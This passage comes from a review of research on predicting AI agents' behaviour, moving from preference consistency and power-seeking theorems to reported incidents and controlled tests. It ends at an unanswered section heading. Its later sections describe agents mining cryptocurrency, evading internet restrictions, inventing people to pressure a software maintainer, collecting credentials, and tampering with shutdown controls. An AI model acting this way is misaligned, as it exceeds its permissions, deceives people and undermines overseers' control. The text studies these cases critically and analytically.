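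John Wentworth and David Lorell replied to this kind of objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. If one member loves mountains and the other loves the sea, they will block many swaps that would help one a lot and hurt the other a little. If they agree in advance to accept all such swaps, both can expect to gain, and the committee then acts as if it had a single complete ranking. This is a good reason to expect some agents to become more consistent, but a weaker one than a sure loss would be. It applies only if the agent can commit in advance and expects to face many such swaps.

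The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but doubts the common defence of this assumption, which is that optimisation will eliminate agents open to sure losses. Training can penalise only the losses that occur during training, so a system that never meets anything that exploits its cyclic preferences could keep them indefinitely. Whether a given agent chooses consistently therefore has to be tested by experiment.

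### How consistent are language models' preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether a single utility function could describe a language model's choices. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They then showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time, and the models had to pick one. They presented every pair in both orders and, in most experiments, repeated each prompt ten times.

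They fitted each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which allows for some randomness in the answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means are 1.0 and 0.5 and each variance is 0.125, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The more capable models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more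 than 60 per cent of the time.

Utilities fitted to a model's choices can reveal preferences that a direct question would miss. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and the researchers note that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright.

Averaging over both orders of the options hides one kind of inconsistency. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose by label when they had no clear preference, with GPT-4o picking option A and Claude picking option B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and the utilities fit better after averaging. But a forecaster predicting a single answer also has to allow for the label.

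The preference cycles that remain may not be random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare items within four sets of 50, including dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

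If a single ranking plus random noise could explain the models' answers, a model that usually picks i over j and j over k would have to pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every test, even when the wording and order of the options were kept the same.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent. A model that uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three, even though every answer comes from a consistent ranking. On the car dilemmas, the best fit used the equivalent of one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human respondents and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In tests on artificial data, the method was less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer. If this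 explanation is right, a forecaster who knows a model's average preferences may be able to predict the proportions in a thousand answers but not reliably predict the next answer.

Preferences shown in forced choices may also have little effect on other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. AI judges that couldn't see the promise compared texts written for an outcome the model ranked high with texts written for one it ranked low.

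The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since adding a direct appeal for effort raised the win rate to 76.8 per cent. Texts written under the promise of a plainly harmful outcome were worse than those written with no promise, and won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons. The utilities therefore predicted a model's next forced choice well, but not the quality of its writing.

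### Are their mistakes consistent?

Consistency also matters when an agent fails, because a forecaster can plan for a mistake that repeats. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random, using the identity

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average.

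Suppose two programs write code that must pass ten tests. The first fails the same test on every attempt. The second fails each test one time in ten, at random. Both have an error of 0.1, but the first program's error is all bias. For the second, bias² is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so variance makes up 90 per cent of its error. Hägele and colleagues call this fraction error-incoherence.

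Researchers ran models at least 30 times on each item, including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on items where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that sorting questions by reasoning length doesn't settle the original paper's conclusion. Questions that take more reasoning do tend to be harder, but the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, even though accuracy was similar, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

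Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The LessWrong writer RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that the data don't support this. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models made less random errors on four of five groups of questions. The measure also ignores how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent, although it hardly ever errs and might pursue a harmful goal very competently. A member of the research team replied, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused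 confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The study had measured only whether errors agree across repeated attempts.

The two studies measure different things, so their findings don't conflict. Mazeika and colleagues average repeated answers and ask whether the averages on different questions form one ranking. Hägele and colleagues study the scatter that averaging removes, mostly on tasks with a right answer. A person can have a settled ranking of restaurants and still get lost in a different way on each trip to the favourite. Consistent preferences help to forecast what a model will choose, while consistent errors help to forecast how it will fail. Errors seem to be less consistent on long tasks, but on short tasks they can be very repeatable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly got the same few questions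 wrong.

### When the surroundings change

An agent with perfectly consistent choices can still be unpredictable in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much its past behaviour reveals about what it will do there. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. Such a model describes which things usually occur together and what would happen if someone forced a variable to a new value. Another theorem suggests that any sufficiently general agent must have one.

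An agent is called grounded in a setting if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision there. The forecaster has records of those results but can't see the model. After a change, the agent is weakly predictable if the forecaster can rule out at least one decision, because every internal model that fits the records makes some alternative better. It is strongly predictable if the forecaster can rule out all decisions but one.

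Their Theorem 1 covers a change that fixes some variable Z at the value z. Let Y be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be what the agent observes before deciding. E₁ and P₁ are the averages and probabilities in the records when the agent makes decision 1, and E₀ and P₀ are those for decision 0. From the records, the forecaster calculates

lowest value of decision 1 = E₁[Y | c, z] P₁(c, z) / (P₁(c, z) + 1 − P₁(z))

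highest value of decision 0 = (E₀[Y | c, z] P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)) / (P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)).

If the first number is larger than the second, the agent will not make decision 0, whatever its internal model. With more than two decisions, the forecaster can rule one out exactly when some alternative beats it in this comparison. The term 1 − P(z) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. Nobody has seen how those cases would have turned out if Z had been z, so the agent could believe anything about them.

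Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that gives patients treatment 0 or treatment 1 and tries to maximise the number who get well. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels. The records show these shares of patients under each treatment:

| Blood pressure and result | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, gets well | 20% | 40% |
| Level 1, stays ill | 20% | 0% |
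| Level 0, gets well | 20% | 20% |
| Level 0, stays ill | 40% | 40% |

Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it cured everyone at that level and treatment 0 cured only half. The 60 per cent of patients who would have been at level 0 without the second drug may differ from the rest in some hidden way, such as fitness, that affects both blood pressure and recovery.

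Two internal models fit the table exactly but imply opposite treatments for patients on the drug. In the first, 80 per cent of these patients would get well with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. In the second, 40 per cent would get well with treatment 1 and 80 per cent with treatment 0. The AI would have behaved the same way under either model until the drug arrived.

Theorem 1 gives the full range of possibilities. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures only the 40 per cent already seen to recover at level 1, while treatment 0 cures its 20 per cent and all the unknown 60 per cent, so the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it cures only its 20 per cent while treatment 1 cures everyone, so the difference is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the forecaster can't rule out either treatment. The records still help a little, because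 without them both bounds would be −1.

The forecast would be possible if more of the original patients had been at level 1. Suppose 90 per cent had been, and that treatment 1 still cured all of them and treatment 0 still cured half. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 90 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent, so the AI would have to choose treatment 1. The same holds whenever more than two thirds of the patients are at level 1.

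Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original setting can be wrong by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The AI may also have learned to pursue something slightly different from recovery. If its own measure of success agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient gets well, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. The forecaster can learn nothing from past behaviour if the two measures are unrelated, or if the forecaster and the AI know that something affecting blood pressure has changed but not how. Economists face a similar problem, the Lucas critique, when a new policy changes the behaviour they are trying to forecast.

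Experience in several settings narrows the range, especially if somebody has already fixed some of the same variables in those settings. Data from the new setting also narrows it. For example, if the AI moves to an older population, and both it and the forecaster know that 90 per cent of these patients are at level 1, the bound for treatment 1 rises from −1 to −0.55, even if nobody knows why the population differs. The bound for treatment 0 stays at −1.

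Knowing the causes can help even more. If a recorded variable, such as age, accounts for the whole link between blood pressure and whatever else affects recovery, the forecaster can use patients of the same age who were already at level 1 to estimate how the unseen patients would fare. In the simplest case, nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI's model reflects this. The remaining 60 per cent would then respond to the drug like everyone else at level 1, and the AI would choose treatment 1.

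## Why agents with different goals may seek the same resources

Some of what an agent wants may be easy to guess even if the forecaster has no record of its past choices, or only a record from a very different setting. A hospital and a casino have different purposes, for example, but both need money, electricity and reliable staff. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals.

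In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with different goals may seek the same resources. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists the six drives in Omohundro's paper: self-improvement, rationality, keeping the same utility function, avoiding counterfeit utility, self-protection, and gathering resources and using them efficiently. A chess robot that edited its own record of wins would be producing counterfeit utility. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

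The usual form of this claim comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He also argues in the paper that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a forecaster can't work out what an agent wants from how intelligent it is.

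If Bostrom is right, a forecaster can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares need this kind of forecast because they expect a conflict over resources with AI systems whose goals nobody can foresee.

### A fork in the road

Suppose an agent must choose between two roads and can't turn back. The left road leads to a single end state, A. The right road leads to a hub, where the agent can choose B, C or D. The forecaster doesn't know which end state the agent prefers, and models this uncertainty by drawing a value for each one independently from the same distribution, with no ties.

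Each of the four end states is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them lie beyond the hub, so an agent that picks the best will turn right with probability 3/4. If 99 of 100 end states lay beyond the hub, the probability would be 99 per cent. The agent doesn't have to value the hub itself, which is useful only as a route to the end states beyond it.

The result depends on the values being independent. Suppose A is a night in one hotel, and B, C and D are three identical rooms in another. An agent will value the three rooms equally, so there are only two values to compare, and the probability falls to 1/2.

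### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action will lead from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. A reward n steps away counts only γⁿ as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

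Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect when it starts from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by probability. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present position, which it can no longer change. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

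Let each reward be a random number between 0 and 1, and let γ be 0.9. An agent stuck at A with a reward of r collects a total of 10r. Subtracting r leaves 9r, and multiplying by 1/9 gives r, so A's power is the average value of r, which is 0.5. An agent at the hub can settle in the best of three end states, so the hub's power is the average of the highest of three such random numbers, which is 0.75.

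Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it need not involve control over anyone else. How much power a state offers depends on which goals the forecaster thinks likely. For example, if the forecaster is certain that the agent values only state A, then A offers the most power.

### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues avoid having to choose a distribution by counting rearrangements. They can start with any reward function, such as one that assigns 10 to A, 5 to B, 3 to C and 0 to D. These four numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and they call the full set an orbit. The agent should turn left in the six arrangements where A has the 10, and right in the other 18.

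Here, one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set of options always wins or ties.

The proof pairs up reward functions. If a function makes A the best outcome, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the agent prefer to turn right. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so every function that favours the left road has its own partner that favours the right. At least half of each orbit therefore favours the right road or is indifferent.

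The theorem applies only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that the states beyond the road with fewer options can be relabeled to match possibilities beyond the other. The result also depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next step compares A with the hub itself and is equally likely to prefer either. For an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run, only the places where it can settle matter.

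A patient agent will tend to avoid shutdown, a state it can't leave, if it could instead settle in any of several other states. This is because most reward functions give at least one of those states a higher reward than shutdown. The agent may still pass through any state that it can leave again. For example, a robot may cross the middle of a room even if it won't stay there permanently.

More power doesn't always make an option better. Suppose a short road leads to C and D, and a slightly longer one leads to B, C and D. The longer road has a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the short one, but only a third of agents take it, because those that like C or D best take the short road. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with the same numbers.

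### Agents that don't choose the best

Real agents rarely find the best possible plan, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents can tend to seek power without finding it. Suppose an agent in Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end the game with an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The table shows how many of the six make each kind of agent more likely to choose fruit, and how many make it more likely to choose the ghost.

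| How the agent chooses | Fruit likelier | Ghost likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Usually takes the highest, with occasional slips | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

None of these agents favours the ghost more often than the fruit. For each of them, the larger set of outcomes can be chosen in more ways. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if rearranging its goals can move its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. An agent that always picks the ghost, whatever its utilities, is not retargetable, so it breaks the pattern.

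They also strengthened the earlier result. In the fork, if a reward function favours turning left, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D gives three different reward functions that favour turning right. So at least three times as many rearrangements favour the right road as the left. In general, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, the ratio is at least n to 1.

The last row of the table shows that an agent can survive more often without wanting power. The agent in that row picks an outcome at random, and survives more often only because there are two kinds of fruit and one ghost. It still has to be competent enough to reach the outcome it picked. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that tossed a coin at the fork would reach the hub only half the time.

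Competence therefore makes the forecast more reliable. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. It would stay in the first room if a key there were worth more than a sword farther away, and leave if someone swapped the two rewards. A forecaster can predict less from the weaker algorithm's goals because most of them don't change what it does.

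### Using what the agent doesn't care about

The fork shows why an agent might keep its options open, but not why it would collect energy or land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the world into regions. At each step, an agent assigns resources to regions, and those resources determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region, and the agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility.

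Suppose an agent wants to paint as many walls as possible. Each wall takes one unit of energy, and the agent has three units. It doesn't care what happens to a nearby meadow. But if it uses two units to build solar panels there, it will get back those two units plus four more, so it can paint seven walls instead of three.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it borrows resources that the agent isn't using elsewhere, returns them all, and produces something new. They prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent never leaves it worse off, because the agent can still do everything it was going to do in the other regions.

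The agent gains only if it has a use for the resources. If there are only three walls, the panels make no difference, and the agent has no reason to build them or to avoid building them. If there are plenty of walls, even an agent that likes the meadow may cover it with panels. An agent that valued an untouched meadow as much as two painted walls would still build, because the panels let it paint four more. The meadow is safe only if the agent values it more than four painted walls.

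An agent can use a place even if it is indifferent to it, so a powerful AI would not necessarily leave people alone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking. This counts against the argument, made by others, that intelligent systems will become ethical because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal.

But the model assumes that the agent knows exactly what every action will do and that the meadow has no owner who might fight back. An owner who would smash the panels could make taking the meadow far less worthwhile. How often an agent will seize resources therefore depends on how well other people can defend them, which the theorem doesn't address.

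### How strong is the bias?

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices this makes more likely. Such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, or give it more choices later, though it is not certain to make them.

These biases can be weak. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of C and D, and that the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The gamble is best 7/24 of the time, or about 29 per cent, and each certain option is best about 35 per cent of the time. An agent with no bias would choose each option a third of the time. The gamble is best less often because the best of three options usually has a high value, and averaging C and D makes an extreme value less likely. A forecaster who bet on this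 bias would win only slightly more often than one who guessed.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival. Clark quotes Gallow's conclusion that we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will make choices that promote its survival. Gallow starts from different assumptions than Turner and colleagues, so this need not contradict their result about shutdown. In the fork, staying alive helps only because it keeps several end states within reach. If staying alive led to only one end state, and shutdown led to one other, the odds would be even.

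Gallow also points out that a bias towards keeping options isn't a bias towards making them as secure as possible. An agent may choose the road with the hub without first disarming everyone who might block it. Taking power away from people could even reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The third and strongest is that they will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

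Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few would harm others to get a lot, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI will be catastrophic has to show that AI agents would seek power on that last scale, and evidence that they would want some resources isn't enough to show this.

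The theorems come closest to the weakest claim. Turner and colleagues say an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, such as saving whales or helping people. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

Thorstad's best objection is that counting the ways an agent's goals could be rearranged doesn't show which goals it is likely to have. In his example, a passer-by can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The choice has the same structure as the fork, with help on one side and three crimes on the other. If the values were rearranged at random, a crime would be the best choice in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, but nobody thinks passers-by are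 three times as likely to commit a crime as to help. People's values come from their upbringing and character, so adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make them more dangerous.

Thorstad thinks the same is true of AI systems that learn their values from reasonably good training. When asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the language model GPT-4o offered sensible strategies and refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that such systems understand what people mean by a goal, but a model's answers are weaker evidence than its behaviour while carrying out a task.

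Training shapes an agent's values for situations like those it was trained in, but may leave its values for new situations undetermined. Clark reports that in 2023 Krakovna and Kramar assumed an agent learns some goal that fits its training, and argued that it is then likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This describes a forecaster's uncertainty better than treating every goal as equally likely, but they also had to assume something about how training leaves those goals undetermined.

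Another of Thorstad's objections is about what counts as a state. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each one the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states and the rest of the world has three, and all the values are independent, the best state is in Dreamland about 97 per cent of the time. Most agents would then choose to go there, and the danger would be easy to remove.

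Few people would rely on this trick, because a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep are much alike. Their values wouldn't be independent, as with the three hotel rooms. But then a forecaster can't simply count states, and has to judge which differences between them an agent is likely to care about, which requires some knowledge of its goals. I think this weakens the shutdown result more than the case for resources, because energy and money can produce results that differ in many ways an agent might care about.

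### When options can't be ranked

Tarsney asks how much a forecaster can predict from almost complete ignorance of an agent's goals. The agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and its utilities are random. The forecaster assumes only that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of utilities, that no range of utilities is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

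Power here means the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Suppose one road leads to B and another leads to a choice between B and C. Suppose also that half of all agents prefer C, so they take the second road. The other half prefer B, which they can get by either road, so they choose a road by tossing a coin. A randomly chosen agent therefore has a 3/4 chance of taking the second road. An agent is likely to choose this kind of extra power, but not certain to, because it may have no use for the extra option.

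Tarsney proves that any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose more power if that power extends its options in every direction, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. An extra supply of some all-purpose resource might extend an agent's options this way by raising its chances of success whatever it wants.

In most real choices, however, gaining one option means losing another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

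Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule one out or raise the chance of one to 1/2, with the remaining outcomes equally likely. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It expects a utility of 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, and 5/6 if it raises the chance of a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It expects 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome, and 1/2 if it raises the chance of the good one. The two agents want different kinds of power, so a forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent is choosing can't predict which option it will take.

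The forecast is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, because such power is almost as good as possible for every goal. The better an agent expects to do without trying to gain power, the higher its chance of success must be to justify the attempt. Suppose absolute power has a utility of 1 and a failed attempt to gain it has a utility of 0. An agent that expects a utility of 0.6 if it does nothing should try if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it expects 0.95, the chance has to be above 95 per cent.

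The forecast's usefulness therefore depends on the world as well as the agent. Tarsney expects convergence to predict much less if future AI systems live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, and can gain power only at great risk. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and won't give way.

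### A direction without a rate or an amount

A forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goal can make only a limited prediction from these theorems. If one option keeps open a larger set of results, the sets are similar in the required way, and the forecaster has no reason to expect the agent to favour the smaller set, then the agent is more likely to choose the option with the larger set. Evidence about the goal should change that prediction. For example, a forecaster who learns that the agent wants A should predict that it will turn left, however many roads lead from the hub.

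In the fork example, 3/4 is the forecaster's probability that a single agent with an unknown goal will turn right, not the rate at which agents turn right. A thousand copies of that agent have the same goal and will all take the same road, so the forecaster should expect either a thousand right turns or none.

The theorems also do not predict how much an agent will give up for power. Suppose the road to the hub has a toll of 0.25. If values range from 0 to 1, the probability of turning right falls from 75 per cent to about 50. If values range only from 0.49 to 0.51, a toll of 0.005 has the same effect. Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". To estimate the magnitude, a forecaster has to learn how much more the agent values some results than others.

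## Whether AI agents have sought resources and resisted shutdown

Omohundro published his list of six drives in 2008, long before any AI system could carry out a varied task on its own, so later evidence can test the list as a forecast. Most of the agents in that evidence are language models that can run commands on a computer and take many steps without a person approving each one.

To test the forecast, we need to know whether agents take resources or resist shutdown when nobody has asked them to, whether they do it because it helps them reach a goal, as Omohundro's argument requires, and whether more capable agents do it more often. An agent might also take resources because it misread its instructions or copied something from its training text, and neither case would be evidence for the forecast.

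### What agents did unasked

*Let It Flow* (December 2025) describes ROME, a programming agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and the behaviour that led to success is strengthened. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the traffic came back in several runs, always while the agent was running code. ROME had diverted some of the processors to mining cryptocurrency, doing calculations that a digital-currency network pays for. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

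No task called for either action. The team described them as "instrumental side effects", but it's unclear what goal they served. Mining helps only an agent that can collect and spend the coins, and the team didn't report where any coins went, how many episodes there were, or any of the agent's reasoning. ROME may have been gathering money for later use. It may also have stumbled on mining while trying out commands, or repeated a pattern from its training text, since people who break into servers often use them for mining. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported in March that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to requests for comment.

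The motive is easier to see in an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Researchers entered it in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post publicly. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, then published its result. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring, and later restored limited access.

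*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a more serious case. It covers 122 runs of a security challenge in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

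The 19 actions weren't independent. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the actions, noted that nobody had told the agents how they could use the open internet. These mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

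The incident closest to Omohundro's forecast also happened in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were looking for answers to their test questions, but some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the agents as a group. Other agents noticed this and refused to take part.

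### Lessons from talking apes

These incidents show that the behaviour occurs, but striking cases have misled researchers before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people thought she had invented a word. But researchers in the field mostly recorded the most impressive signs, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

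The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and just repeated a request for an orange. The records fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim kept signing until somebody gave him what he wanted.

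Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, found similar weaknesses in AI research. Researchers relied on anecdotes, left out control conditions, and sometimes prompted the behaviour they were looking for, for instance by telling a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". The ROME incident has the same problem as Washoe's swan, because nobody outside the team knows how many episodes passed without mining. AISI's later report does give the number of runs, but it has no comparison group, such as agents that attempted the same challenge under clear rules about the internet.

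### How often it happens in controlled tests

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs. In one, a team's cloud services will soon slow down because its budget is running short. The agent can scale the services back, request an extension, or transfer credits from another team, though a transfer requires the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit an analysis before its machine shuts down, and it can take a shortcut by tampering with the shutdown controls.

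Each job came in eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 10 × 7 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs. After each run, a program checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. The count therefore didn't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning, except in two cases that the researchers added by hand.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent), including 18 in which the rules permitted it. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while the other eight models took the shortcut in only 2.2 per cent of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 84.9 per cent of cases.

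In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking beyond what a task required. They had seven models maintain a Linux computer through sequences of ten jobs. An agent that set up remote login, for example, would count as seeking power if it also gave itself permanent access. A language model judged the records of 2,800 tasks and flagged 51, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, the researchers estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to 5.56 per cent, depending on the model.

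Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often started jobs that nobody had assigned yet, so part of its score reflects confusion. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers told a model to seek extra privileges, so it can recognise obvious cases. But people checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had not flagged, and may have missed subtler cases.

### Do agents do it for instrumental reasons?

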